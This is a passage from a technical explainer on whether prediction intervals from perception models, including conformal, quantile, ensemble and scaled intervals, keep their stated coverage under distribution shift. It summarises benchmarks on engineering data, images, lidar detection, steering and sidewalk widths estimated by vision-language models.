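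R is the list of all n + 1 residuals, including the new one, and Rⁱ is the same list with the new case and calibration case i swapped. This version also covers gradual drift, where every calibration case may come from a slightly different distribution. If the cases are independent, each term is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. The factor of two arises because a swap changes two places in the list. The simpler proof avoids it because all its calibration cases come from one distribution.

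Even a small distance can matter at high nominal coverage, because the bound subtracts it from the coverage level. With 99.9% intervals and a distance of 0.01, the miscoverage rate could rise under the bound from 0.1% to as much as 1.1%, eleven times the stated rate. The distance also has no direction, so coverage can rise even when the distance is large.

### Could a shift make the intervals too wide instead?

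Coverage rises when the new inputs are easier. If all traffic in the earlier example is near, the same fixed interval covers 95.7% of it. If the noise halves, a 90% Gaussian interval covers 99.9%. Barber and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance whether coverage will rise or fall.

They also give a real example of noise that rose and then fell, using two and a half years of data on electricity transfers between two Australian states. With the same refitted 90% intervals as in their simulation, coverage dropped well below 90% during a long, noisier period in the middle and later recovered, averaging 85.2% overall. After they shuffled the same 3,444 records into random order, which makes them exchangeable, coverage averaged 89.9%.

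However, gains and losses do not balance, because coverage of 90% can rise by at most 10 points but fall by up to 90. If the noise were equally likely to halve or to double, average coverage would be (99.9% + 58.9%) / 2, or about 79%. Adding bias in either direction to unbiased Gaussian predictions also lowers the coverage of intervals centred on them.

Training provides another reason to expect larger errors. At input x, the expected squared error is

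E[ (y − ŷ)² | x ] = σ²(x) + ( m(x) − ŷ(x) )²,

where σ²(x) is the noise variance and m(x) the mean of the true value. A shift can move the vehicle towards inputs with more noise or less. The second term is the model's own misfit, and training made it small on average over the training inputs. Inputs that were rare or absent in training had little or no influence on the fit, so the misfit there can be large.

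Fitting a straight line to the curve y = x² illustrates this. The best line over inputs from 0 to 1 is y = x − 1/6, with a typical misfit of 0.07. Between 1 and 2, the same line's typical misfit is 1.16, about 16 times as large. This example has no noise, so the whole increase comes from using the line outside the range where it was fitted. A shift towards easy, familiar scenes can still reduce the total error, because lower noise may outweigh any extra misfit.

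### A benchmark with graded shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, preprint, October 2026) measured how coverage changes as the shift becomes more severe. It tested nominal 95% intervals on seven public engineering datasets at three levels of shift.

At the first level, training and test cases came from a random split of the same data. At the second, the two sets overlapped but contained different mixes of cases. For most datasets, Lawal and colleagues chose one variable, such as outdoor temperature, and made cases with high values less likely to enter the training data. A case one standard deviation above the average had an 18% chance of entering, and a case one standard deviation below had an 82% chance. At the third level, the hard shift, they trained on one range or regime and tested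 on another. The last column of the table shows how much prediction error grew from the first level to the third, as the median over 11 methods.

| Quantity predicted | Training data under hard shift | Test data under hard shift | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4 times |
| Remaining life of jet engines | One type of fault | A second type of fault added | 1.4 times |
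| Carbon monoxide in city air | Before 1 December | From 1 December | 2 times |
| Strength of concrete | Up to 28 days old | Older | 3.6 times |
| Heating load of buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6 times |
| Compressor wear in ship turbines | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times |
| Water resistance of yachts | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70 times |

The study compared 12 methods and tuned each one only on data from the training conditions, as an engineer would have to do before deployment. Every test was repeated with five random seeds. The next table gives average coverage over the seven datasets for seven of the methods. Each dataset's test cases are split into a few groups, for example by speed or humidity, and the worst-group column averages the lowest group coverage from each dataset.

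| Method | Random split | Overlapping shift | Worst group, overlapping shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval (split conformal) | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Gaussian process with conformal scaling | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
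| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| NGBoost (decision trees) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% |

The fixed interval did as well as any method on the random split but missed more than half of the true values under hard shift. Gaussian processes, whose stated uncertainty usually grows with distance from the training data, kept more coverage but gave much wider intervals. With conformal scaling, their average width under hard shift was 67% of the range of true values, compared with 22% for the fixed interval. A twelfth method, which reweights the calibration cases, gave no finite interval for 85% of the hard-shift cases.

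Coverage depended more on the kind of hard shift than on the method. It averaged 46% on the five datasets where the test inputs lay outside the training range, and 81% on the engine and air-quality data, where the test inputs overlapped the training range but their relation to the true value changed.

In the heating data, the fixed interval covered only 3% of the buildings with 40% glazing. Its model consists of decision trees, which predict a constant beyond the last value they were trained on. Two other tree-based methods in the benchmark predicted an average load of 22.8 kWh/m² for these buildings, the same as for buildings with 25% glazing, although the true average was 25.4. Camera networks do not usually extrapolate as constants, so this failure may not carry over to them. The fixed interval's model had the smallest average error of all the methods under hard shift, so poor accuracy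 in general doesn't explain the interval's low coverage.

Growth in average error was a good sign of lost coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 77 combinations of method and dataset. Some correlation is expected because both are calculated from the same residuals. The combinations are also not independent, since they share only seven datasets. Measuring the growth in error requires true values from the new conditions, so engineers cannot detect it from the old validation data alone.

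In the air-quality data, all the methods that Lawal and colleagues followed month by month covered between 93% and 97% of true values on held-out hours from before December. In each month from December to March, one of the Gaussian processes covered only 69% to 74%. Tuning on the old data also didn't protect against hard shift. Improvements on held-out training data predicted improvements at the first two levels of shift, but the correlation fell to 0.04 under hard shift.

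The benchmark is evidence that the mechanism occurs in real and simulated engineering data, but its percentages are not estimates for road vehicles. Three of the datasets come from simulators, only the air-quality data were collected over time in a field deployment, and each dataset has a single cut-off for the hard shift. All the inputs are short lists of numbers, whereas Gustafsson and colleagues used images in their tests of shifted data.

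## How far has coverage fallen in tests on images and road scenes?

In a benchmark of medical, satellite and aerial images, Gustafsson and colleagues found that intervals covering exactly 90% of true values on validation images covered only 55% to 89% on six sets of real test images. The benchmark included no road scenes. Tests on road perception have also found overconfident intervals, but they provide less evidence about how interval widths set on earlier data perform in new conditions.

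### Design of the image benchmark

The benchmark has eight image datasets, or 12 counting variants. Six of the 12 contain synthetic images, and the rest contain real ones. Each image is only 64 × 64 pixels, and the network estimates a single number from it, such as a count of cells.

Gustafsson and colleagues compared five basic methods:

- **Fixed interval:** the quantile recipe, with the validation images as the calibration set.
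- **Ensemble:** five networks, whose disagreement sets the width.
- **Gaussian:** one network that outputs a mean and a variance.
- **Gaussian ensemble:** five such networks, whose variances and disagreement together set the width.
- **Quantile regression:** one network that outputs the two ends of the interval directly.

The last four methods give each image its own width, but the raw intervals need not have 90% coverage. For each validation image, the researchers therefore computed how far the true value y lay outside its interval from L to U,

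E = max(L − y, y − U),

which is negative when the true value lies inside. They took the 90% quantile of these values, Q, and changed every interval to run from L − Q to U + Q. All five methods then covered exactly 90% of the validation values.

Every method used a ResNet34, a standard image network, with the same training settings on all datasets. Training always ran for 75 rounds, so the validation images did not determine when it stopped. The results are averages over five trained networks or five ensembles. The validation sets contain 1,000 to 6,116 images, so if those images were independent, chance would typically move test coverage by only about one percentage point.

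### Values missing from the training range

Coverage stayed close to 90% when validation and test images came from the same source. In the Cells dataset, networks count up to 200 cells in simulated microscope images, and in ChairAngle they estimate the angle, from 0° to 90°, of a computer-drawn chair. All five methods covered between 89.9% and 91.2% of the true values on these two datasets.

For Cells-Tails, Gustafsson and colleagues then limited the training and validation images to those showing 51 to 150 cells, while the test images show 1 to 200. Coverage fell to between 50% and 59%, and the Gaussian ensemble had the highest. They also widened the range of the test images in four steps, and coverage fell as the range grew.

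These totals depend heavily on how many test images lie outside the training range, which the designers chose. If the true values are evenly spread and coverage inside the range remains 90%, the half of the Cells-Tails test images inside the range contributes 45 percentage points to total coverage. The fixed interval's total is 55.4%, so the other half contributes 10.4 points. By this rough calculation, coverage outside the range is about 21%.

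| Dataset | Part missing from training | Fixed interval, all images | Fixed interval, missing part | Gaussian ensemble, all images | Gaussian ensemble, missing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | Both ends, half of the range | 55% | 21% | 59% | 27% |
| Cells-Gap | Middle, half of the range | 64% | 38% | 71% | 51% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | Both ends, a third of the range | 62% | 5% | 62% | 5% |
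| ChairAngle-Gap | Middle, a third of the range | 66% | 18% | 73% | 39% |

By this estimate, both methods do better in gaps within the training range than outside it. Varying the interval width helps in the gaps but makes no difference for chairs turned further than any in the training images.

### Changes in real images

The test images differ from the validation images more in some of the six real-world datasets than in others. The table shows test coverage for intervals that all had 90% coverage on the validation images.

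| Number estimated | Validation images | Test images | Fixed interval | Ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth of a region | African countries | Other African countries | 87% | 87% | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | Contracted hearts | Relaxed hearts | 60% | 71% | 73% | 80% | 71% |
| Area of a brain tumour | Random scans | Other random scans | 89% | 88% | 87% | 87% | 88% |
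| Area of a skin lesion | Austria | Australia | 71% | 74% | 80% | 82% | 72% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Two collections | A third, from another hospital | 84% | 81% | 59% | 55% | 68% |
| Area of buildings | Austin and Chicago | Rural Austria | 64% | 77% | 70% | 81% | 76% |
| Average | | | 76% | 80% | 76% | 79% | 76% |

No method reached 90% coverage on any of these datasets. The fixed interval had the lowest coverage on the heart, skin and building images, but the highest on the nuclei and, narrowly, the tumours. It covered 76% of true values on average, compared with 76% to 80% for the methods with varying widths.

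On validation images, the Gaussian ensemble's intervals, which vary in width, were on average about 15% narrower than the fixed interval for both the building and heart datasets. Yet on the test images, they covered 17 percentage points more of the building areas and 19 points more of the heart volumes than the fixed interval did.

The order reversed for cell nuclei. The Gaussian ensemble's intervals were 12% wider than the fixed interval on validation images, but their coverage on the test images was 29 percentage points lower than the fixed interval's. Gustafsson and colleagues do not know why. This may be because the network computes the width from the image, so differences in how hospitals stain tissue can affect the width as well as the prediction. Their tables give widths only for validation images, so they do not show whether the intervals became too narrow on the test images.

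The heart dataset resembles the earlier example of the moved camera. A network trained only on contracted hearts, which hold less blood, will probably underestimate the volume of relaxed ones. Most of the volumes outside their intervals would then lie above them. If the errors were unbiased and Gaussian, a coverage of 60% would mean they were about twice as large as on the validation images.

Coverage can fall without a deliberate change. On the brain scans, which the researchers divided at random, it was still one to three points below 90%. Some of that shortfall may be due to chance, because the test images come from so few scans.

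Coverage also varied more between networks once the images changed. The fixed interval's coverage varied by about ±0.3 points between the five trained networks on Cells, but by ±6.9 points on the building images, although all five had the same design and training data. A developer who tests one trained network under new conditions therefore can't assume that the next version will have similar coverage there, even if the two have similar coverage on familiar images.

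Geographic distance was a poor guide to the loss of coverage. Gustafsson and colleagues repeated the building test with images from Kitsap County in Washington State and from Vienna, which they thought might be closer to the American training cities than rural Austria is, but coverage showed no clear pattern across the three places. The increase in average error from validation to test images was a better guide. Coverage was generally lower where error grew more, as in the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, though the cell nuclei were the clear exception.

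Most of the findings held when much of the evaluation was repeated with 80% and 95% intervals. But the benchmark covers only one network design, small images and a few kinds of change. In the main test on buildings, for example, all 3,890 test images are pieces of aerial photographs from a single region. The benchmark's percentages show that large losses of coverage occur on real images, but they don't predict how much coverage would be lost with a camera on a car.

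### Letting the network abstain

A system could avoid bad intervals by giving none for unfamiliar images. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this with five further methods, most of which compare each new image with the training images:

1. The network summarises every training image as a list of 512 numbers.
2. A mixture of four Gaussian distributions describes where these lists typically lie.
3. For a new image, the system computes how probable its list is under that mixture.
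4. If the probability is below a threshold, the system outputs no interval. The threshold rejects 5% of the validation images.

Abstention worked almost perfectly on the synthetic datasets. With the Gaussian method on Cells-Tails, coverage was 89% among the images the system accepted, compared with 54% among all images, but the system accepted only 54% of them. Out of 1,000 images, about 59 would have a true value outside the interval, compared with 456 without abstention, and another 463 would have no interval.

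On the heart images, the same method rejected 29% of cases but raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. Out of 1,000 images, it would reject about 292. The interval would have missed the true value for roughly 94 of those, or 32%, compared with 27% of all images, so rejecting images at random would have been nearly as useful. The method had some success in recognizing unfamiliar images, but unfamiliarity was only weakly related to whether the interval failed.

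Another version measured the average distance to the ten most similar training images. It rejected 16% of the building images, and coverage among the rest fell from 70% to 65%, evidently because many of the rejected images had correct intervals.

None of the five abstaining methods reached 90% coverage on any real-world dataset. The Gaussian ensemble combined with the mixture check came closest to 90% on average across all 12 datasets, and it also gave the fewest intervals. As with detectors that miss objects, coverage among accepted images has to be read together with the share of images that got no interval.

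### A lidar correction on another dataset

For a vehicle, the most relevant test would set an interval width on one set of roads, use it unchanged on another, and count how many true values fall outside the interval. The test on building images has this design but uses aerial photographs. *Can We Trust You?* (Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019) came close with a car detector, but it carried over a correction to varying widths rather than a fixed width, and it measured calibration error instead of coverage.

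Their detector, a modified version of the PIXOR network, finds cars in laser scans viewed from above. They added outputs for the variance of each number that describes a box, such as its position, length and heading. They trained the detector on half of the labelled KITTI data and checked its uncertainty estimates on the other half.

For nearly all of the box outputs, the calibration plot ran above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels. Feng and colleagues' formula counts the true values below each stated percentile, so both deviations mean that too many values lie in the tails. If, for example, 12% of true values lay below the stated 5th percentile and 12% lay above the stated 95th, the 90% intervals would cover only 76%. Feng and colleagues, however, describe the network as underconfident at the low levels and overconfident only at the high ones.

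They then fitted two corrections, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, to half of the held-out KITTI data. Temperature scaling divides each output's predicted variance by a constant specific to that output. Isotonic regression is the recalibration method Kuleshov and colleagues had proposed. The table gives the average gap between stated and observed shares, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points. It includes the class score as well as the box outputs.

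| Correction | Other half of the held-out KITTI data | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 0.218 |
| Temperature scaling fitted on KITTI | 0.059 | 0.126 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on KITTI | 0.011 | 0.120 |
| Temperature scaling fitted on 1% of nuScenes | – | 0.078 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on 1% of nuScenes | – | 0.030 |

nuScenes is a driving dataset from other places, with different weather and sensors. Feng and colleagues conclude that the KITTI corrections generalize well, because they nearly halved the error there. The same numbers also support a less favourable reading. The error left after isotonic regression was eleven times as large on nuScenes as on KITTI, and an average gap of 12 percentage points remained. A correction fitted on 1% of the new data did much better than one fitted on all of the old calibration data.

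These results show that a correction can lose most of its precision when the data change, even though the detector gives each object its own variance. They do not give the coverage of a 90% interval on nuScenes, because calibration error averages over many confidence levels.

In the same study, the detector's error in predicted position kept falling as training continued, but its calibration error tended to rise after round 65. A developer who chose a version by accuracy alone would therefore have ended up with less reliable intervals.

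Errors in different parts of a box were also correlated. For cars almost directly ahead, facing towards or away from the sensor, errors in position along the road and errors in length had a correlation of 0.62. In the examples shown, the detector located the side facing the sensor well but was far off on the opposite side. Separate intervals for position and length do not capture this correlation.

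### How stated uncertainty worsens with new inputs

A moderate rise in prediction error can come with a much larger mismatch between actual and stated errors. Sicking and colleagues measured both on 14 regression datasets, which contain tables of numbers rather than images. They sorted each dataset by the value to predict or by the direction in which its inputs varied most. They held out a tenth of the cases, at one end or somewhere in the middle, and trained on the rest.

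For an ensemble of Gaussian networks, the root-mean-square error was 42% larger on these held-out cases than on ordinary test data, but the Wasserstein distance, which measures the mismatch between stated and actual errors, rose from 0.54 to 5.9. Gaussian errors twice as large as stated would give a distance of only 0.8. With Wasserstein dropout, the researchers' own method, the distance rose only from 0.43 to 1.2. Monte Carlo dropout also ended at 1.2.

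These averages are sensitive to a few extreme results. The median distances were much closer together, and Sicking and colleagues conclude that most methods occasionally perform badly. Their study also applies Wasserstein dropout to SqueezeDet, a compact object detector, but the figures above come from tests on tabular data and are not estimates for road scenes.

### Steering angles

Prediction intervals for steering angles can look well calibrated because most highway driving is almost straight. Hoffmann and Klein (2021), in *Marginally Calibrated Response Distributions for End-to-End Learning in Autonomous Driving*, studied networks that estimate the steering angle directly from a picture of the road. Their method outputs a probability distribution for the angle, and they suggest handing control to a human driver when the predicted angle is too uncertain.

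The method provides marginal calibration on the training data. This means that the predicted distributions, averaged over all images, match the overall distribution of steering angles:

average of the predicted distributions = distribution of the observed angles.

This property prevents the network from giving too much probability to sharp turns on a highway where they are rare. But a network can have this property and still give poor forecasts for individual images. For example, a forecast that ignored the image and always repeated the overall distribution would be marginally calibrated. Its 90% interval would cover almost all straight driving but could miss nearly every bend.

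Hoffmann and Klein therefore also examined probabilistic calibration, which is the property that a calibration plot checks. Their method does not guarantee it, but they report that their predictions were well calibrated in this sense, and better calibrated than those of two common alternatives. The ignorant forecast would also pass this check, so the width of the intervals and their coverage on bends matter too.

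All their data came from comma2k19, a collection of more than 33 hours of video from California highways. They made a small version with 43,736 training and 10,472 validation images, from which they removed lane changes and erratic driving by hand. They removed nothing from a larger version, which had 355,543 training and 155,386 validation images. They used the small version to examine how uncertain a network is in simple highway driving, and note that a network trained on it would not be suitable for cities or crowded highways.

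Removing the difficult manoeuvres makes the remaining images easier to predict. Intervals that are reliable on these images may be too narrow during a lane change, when several steering angles can be reasonable. The training and validation images come from the same collection, so the study does not test how the distributions behave on other kinds of road.

### Sidewalk widths from vision-language models

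Four recent vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, gave intervals for sidewalk width that contained fewer than half of the measured widths. For *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?*, Lieu, Cadoni and colleagues (2026) photographed 514 stretches of sidewalk in Seoul in July 2026 and measured the free width of each with a laser distance meter.

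The researchers ran each model 30 times per image to predict the width. They took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 30 predictions as the ends of a nominal 90% interval, so the interval is wider when the predictions vary more.

They then calibrated the intervals on half of the images, using the same correction as Gustafsson and colleagues, and tested them on the other half. A variant of this correction moves the two ends of an interval by different amounts. The table shows averages over 200 random splits of the images.

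| Model | Coverage before calibration | True width below the interval | True width above the interval | Mean interval width before calibration | Mean width after calibrating each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.4% | 50.0% | 7.6% | 0.89 m | 2.01 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.8% | 59.9% | 3.3% | 1.28 m | 2.27 m |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 39.3% | 56.2% | 4.5% | 1.32 m | 2.75 m |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 45.5% | 52.7% | 1.8% | 2.47 m | 3.07 m |

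In nearly all failures, the true width was below the interval, because every model overestimated the width. The median answer was typically 0.4 m too large for GPT-5.2 and 1.05 m too large for InternVL3.5. Lieu and colleagues suggest that the models may estimate the whole paved area instead of the passage that poles and street furniture leave free. Someone in a wheelchair could then meet a gap narrower than the lower end of the interval.

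The intervals failed most often where they were narrowest. In the quarter of images where the answers agreed most closely, the intervals averaged less than 0.5 m wide, and 77% to 90% of the measured widths lay outside them, depending on the model. For the sideways slope of the pavement, the figure reached 96% with GPT-5.2.

Agreement between answers measures repeatability, not accuracy. A rangefinder that always reads 1 m too long gives the same wrong distance every time. In a pilot test with ten images, a fifth model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same answer all 30 times for each image, so its intervals would have had zero width. The researchers left it out of the main study for that reason, although its estimates were about as accurate as those of the other models.

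Calibration raised coverage to between 90.5% and 91.5%, but the intervals were then often too wide to show whether a sidewalk met the width standard. For one image, GPT-5.2's most frequent estimate was 2.0 m, and the calibrated interval was 0.75 m to 2.77 m. The Korean standard requires 2.0 m, or 1.5 m where space is limited, and the interval contains both widths.

Moving both ends of the interval by the same amount also left the failures unbalanced. With Gemini 3 Flash, 9.0% of true widths were still below the interval and 0.4% were above it. Calibrating each end separately balanced the failures and shortened the average interval by 21%.

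The measured sidewalk widths have a standard deviation of 1.36 m. If they followed a Gaussian distribution, a 90% interval based on that spread alone, without using the images, would be about 4.5 m wide, so the 2.01 m interval from GPT-5.2 is a clear improvement. For the sideways slope, the same calculation gives an interval of about 8.0°, while the calibrated intervals from the four models were between 8.2° and 10.0° wide, so the images appear to have contributed nothing useful to them.

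The low coverage before calibration came from intervals that Lieu and colleagues had not yet fitted to measured errors, so it does not show what happens to a calibrated interval on new roads. After they fitted the intervals, coverage was correct on average. However, they divided the images at random, so pictures of the same sidewalk could be in both halves. They warn that coverage would probably be lower at places they had not visited.

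None of the road studies shows how often true values fall outside an interval when engineers set its width on one group of roads and use it unchanged on another. Lieu and colleagues calibrated and tested at the same four sites, and Hoffmann and Klein used a single collection of highway video. Ries and colleagues, who compare fixed and scaled intervals for boxes, split the predictions from each dataset at random. Feng and colleagues moved to another dataset but did not report coverage.

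In the sidewalk study's pilot test, a longer version of the question shifted the models' answers, even though the images were the same. An interval calibrated for one wording may therefore be wrong for another, and Lieu and colleagues advise recalibrating whenever the question changes.

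## Do intervals that vary with the input solve the problem?

Intervals whose width varies with the input can correct the uneven coverage caused by noise that differs between inputs, if the width follows the size of the errors. They give much less protection on inputs unlike the training and calibration data, because the network then extrapolates the width as well as the prediction.

### A network that outputs a variance

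The cheapest way to get a varying width is to give the network a second output. For each input x it then produces a prediction ŷ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and developers train both with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood,

loss = (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ².

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with σ, and the second penalises a large σ. For an error of 2 m, the loss is 7.3 if σ is 0.5 m, 1.2 if σ is 2 m and 2.3 if σ is 10 m. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so the network learns the typical squared error across many similar images. The 90% interval is ŷ ± 1.645σ(x).

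Ries and colleagues use this method and call it "loss attenuation" because a large σ² reduces the effect of an error on training. For the same error in metres, the gradient with respect to the prediction is one sixteenth as large when σ = 2 m as when σ = 0.5 m. Noisy images therefore don't dominate training, but the network can also treat difficult images as noisy instead of learning to predict them better.

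The variance output can capture noise with a visible cause, such as distance, blur or a half-hidden object, and it needs only one run of the network per image. But it learns from training errors, so a large network that fits its training images almost exactly will learn variances that are too small for new images. The factor of 1.645 also assumes that the errors are Gaussian once σ is known.

### Quantile regression

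A network can also output the two ends of the interval directly. For a 90% interval, these are the 5% and 95% quantiles of the true value given the image. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe the usual training loss for a quantile at level τ, the pinball loss:

loss = τ (y − ŷ) if y > ŷ,
loss = (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) otherwise.

At τ = 0.05, the loss is 0.95 for each metre the true value lies below the output and 0.05 for each metre it lies above. The average loss is lowest when exactly 5% of true values lie below the output, as with the lower end in the interval score.

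The sum of the pinball losses for the two ends of the interval is α/2 times the interval score, so training a network on this sum minimises the interval score. The method doesn't assume normally distributed errors, and the two ends can lie at different distances from the central estimate. This suits one-sided errors like those in the sidewalk study, where the models nearly always overestimated the width.

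Intervals with high coverage are difficult to estimate because few training cases determine their ends. For a 99.9% interval, only about one case in 2,000 lies beyond each end. Predicted quantiles, like a predicted variance, also don't guarantee coverage. Romano and colleagues found that quantile intervals from neural networks can cover far fewer true values than stated, while those from a method based on decision trees are often too wide.

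### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of R networks trained separately, often from different random starting points. Dewolf and colleagues give the simplest way to turn their predictions ŷ₁, …, ŷ_R into an interval:

μ(x) = (1/R) Σ ŷ_i(x),
s²(x) = (1/R) Σ ( ŷ_i(x) − μ(x) )²,
interval = μ(x) ± 1.645 s(x).

This kind of disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. The networks' predictions can differ more where training images are scarce, because there is less data to constrain them.

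Noise in the data hardly affects how much the networks disagree. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a car as 44.6, 44.9, 45.0, 45.2 and 45.3 m. Their mean is 45.0 m and their standard deviation is 0.24 m, which gives an interval of ±0.40 m. If the true distance scatters around the mean with a standard deviation of 1.8 m, that interval covers only about 18% of cases. More training data would bring the networks' estimates closer together and narrow the interval further, but the noise would stay the same.

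Developers can include the noise by giving each network a variance output σ_i² and adding the average of these variances to s². The Gaussian ensemble in the image benchmark does this. An ensemble takes R times as much computation as a single network, which matters in a vehicle that processes many images per second. Dewolf and colleagues caution that an ensemble's spread often has no clear meaning as a probability, because a handful of networks only roughly represents all the models that would fit the data.

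### Dividing residuals by an uncertainty estimate

Conformal scaling corrects these estimates using calibration data. It can take any positive uncertainty estimate u(x), such as a network's σ(x) or the spread of an ensemble, as long as developers fix it before they look at the calibration cases. The procedure changes the quantile recipe in only two places:

1. For each of the n calibration cases, compute the scaled residual |y − ŷ(x)| / u(x).
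2. Take q from these values, at the same position as in the quantile recipe.
3. For each new input, report ŷ(x) ± q·u(x).

The rank argument still applies because the scaled residuals are exchangeable whenever the cases are. Average coverage is therefore at least 1 − α, however poor u(x) is. If u(x) is wrong by the same factor for every image, the intervals don't change. For example, if the network always outputs half the correct standard deviation, the scaled residuals and q both double, which cancels the error.

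Scaling can solve the problem in the earlier example, where 90% of objects are near and 10% are far. If u(x) equals the correct standard deviation, every scaled residual follows the same standard bell curve, q is 1.645, and both groups have 90% coverage. Among 1,000 objects, the scaled intervals miss the true distance for about 90 near and 10 far objects, compared with 39 and 61 for the fixed interval.

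The next table shows the result with less accurate estimates. Overall coverage is 90% in every row.

| Uncertainty estimate u(x) | Half-width, near | Half-width, far | Near objects covered | Far objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.5 m near, 2 m far | 0.82 m | 3.29 m | 90% | 90% |
| Too small for far objects: 0.5 m near, 1 m far | 0.90 m | 1.81 m | 93% | 63% |
| The same for all objects | 1.01 m | 1.01 m | 96% | 39% |
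| Random: 0.5 m or 2 m, regardless of distance | 0.76 m or 3.03 m | 0.76 m or 3.03 m | 94% | 58% |
| Reversed: 2 m near, 0.5 m far | 1.23 m | 0.31 m | 99% | 12% |

An estimate that is the same everywhere reproduces the fixed interval. The random estimate raises coverage of far objects from 39% to 58%, but only because its intervals are almost twice as wide on average. A fixed interval of the same average width, ±1.90 m, would cover 66% of far objects and practically all near ones. The reversed estimate gives much lower coverage of far objects than no scaling.

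The coverage guarantee is the same in all five cases, so it doesn't show whether the scaling works. To find out, engineers have to compare coverage between groups, or between narrow and wide intervals.

### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano and colleagues apply the same idea to quantile regression. Their correction, which Gustafsson and colleagues used in the image benchmark, moves both ends of every interval outward by the same amount Q. Developers compute Q from the calibration cases, and a negative Q narrows the intervals. Under exchangeability, average coverage is again at least 1 − α.

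In a simulation with unequal noise and some outliers, the 90% intervals of all three conformal methods covered between 91% and 92% of true values. The fixed interval was 2.91 wide. Scaled intervals were hardly narrower, averaging 2.86, but those from conformalized quantile regression averaged 1.99. Romano and colleagues attribute the difference to better estimates of the quantiles. They also report that conformalized quantile regression gave shorter intervals than competing methods across eleven real datasets.

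Sesia and Candès (2019) compared versions of this method in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* and found that the one by Romano and colleagues typically gave tighter intervals than another published the same year. In *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a network that predicts how far a simulated vehicle will stray from a planned lane change when its steering or drive is impaired.

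The correction adds the same number of metres to every interval, whereas scaling multiplies every width by a constant factor. This matters when the network's intervals are all too narrow by the same proportion. Suppose that in the near-and-far example, the network outputs intervals half as wide as they should be, ±0.41 m for near objects and ±1.645 m for far ones. Scaling would double both and restore 90% coverage in each group. The correction would instead add a Q of about 0.47 m to each side, giving 92% coverage for near objects but only 71% for far ones.

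Zou and colleagues avoid this by making the correction in percentiles instead of metres. Their network estimates the whole distribution of the true value for each input. For every calibration case, they record the percentile at which the true value falls, and they use these records to choose the two percentiles that bound future intervals. If the network's Gaussian forecasts are half as wide as they should be everywhere, the chosen percentiles are more extreme, and the intervals widen by the same factor for near and far objects.

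### Separate quantiles for named groups

Developers can also use a separate fixed width for each group of inputs. They group the calibration cases by a recorded condition, such as weather or predicted distance, compute a q for each group, and apply it to new inputs in that group. Vovk (2012) proves in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that coverage is then at least 1 − α within every group if the data are exchangeable.

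Vovk also gives a small example with a spam filter, which outputs a set of possible labels instead of an interval. With one threshold for all messages and a permitted error rate of 5%, the filter's sets missed the correct label for 3.6% of genuine emails and 9.1% of spam, on average over eight random splits. With separate thresholds for genuine emails and spam, the error rates were 5.1% and 5.2%.

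This method needs no uncertainty estimate, and in the near-and-far example it gives the same intervals as perfect scaling. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. Vovk suggests avoiding groups with fewer than about 100 calibration cases. With the 120 combinations of conditions mentioned earlier, 1,000 cases would leave most groups with too few to give even a finite 90% interval.

The guarantee holds only for the groups that developers choose. If they separate fog from clear weather but not near cars from distant ones, coverage can be 90% in fog overall and still be low for distant cars in fog.

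The vehicle must also identify which group an input belongs to before it outputs the interval. For object classes, Ries and colleagues follow the two-step method of Timans and colleagues. The detector first outputs a set of plausible classes, such as "car" and "truck", with its own coverage guarantee. The box is then assigned the largest q among the classes in that set.

### Fixed and scaled boxes on road images

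Ries and colleagues (May 2026) compared fixed and scaled intervals for the boxes that a detector draws around road users. They used EfficientDet, a compact detector, with a variance output for each of the four box coordinates, and these variances provided u(x). They trained and tested one version on KITTI and another on BDD, a large and varied collection of driving images. They also ran the BDD version on CODA, a dataset of unusual road situations.

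The next table shows the main comparison, with α = 0.1 for each coordinate, and the two-step method on KITTI. Overlap is the IoU of the true box and the enlarged box.

| Test | Coverage, fixed | Coverage, scaled | Overlap, fixed | Overlap, scaled | Reduction in interval score from scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% | 18% |
| BDD | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% | 8% |
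| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% | 11% |
| KITTI, two-step, α = 0.1 | 77% | 76% | 68.5% | 76.7% | 30% |
| KITTI, two-step, α = 0.05 | 88% | 88% | 59.0% | 70.2% | 39% |

Scaling improved overlap and interval score in every test. Ries and colleagues report up to 19% higher overlap and up to 39% lower interval score. These figures match the last row, so they come from the two-step method on KITTI with the stricter α. In the main comparison, overlap rose by 7% to 13% in relative terms.

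Scaling looks better under the two-step method partly because that method makes the fixed intervals worse. With fixed intervals, every object, even an easy one, gets the largest width of any plausible class. At α = 0.1, moving to the two-step method raised the interval score (lower is better) of the fixed intervals by 13% and lowered that of the scaled ones by 3%.

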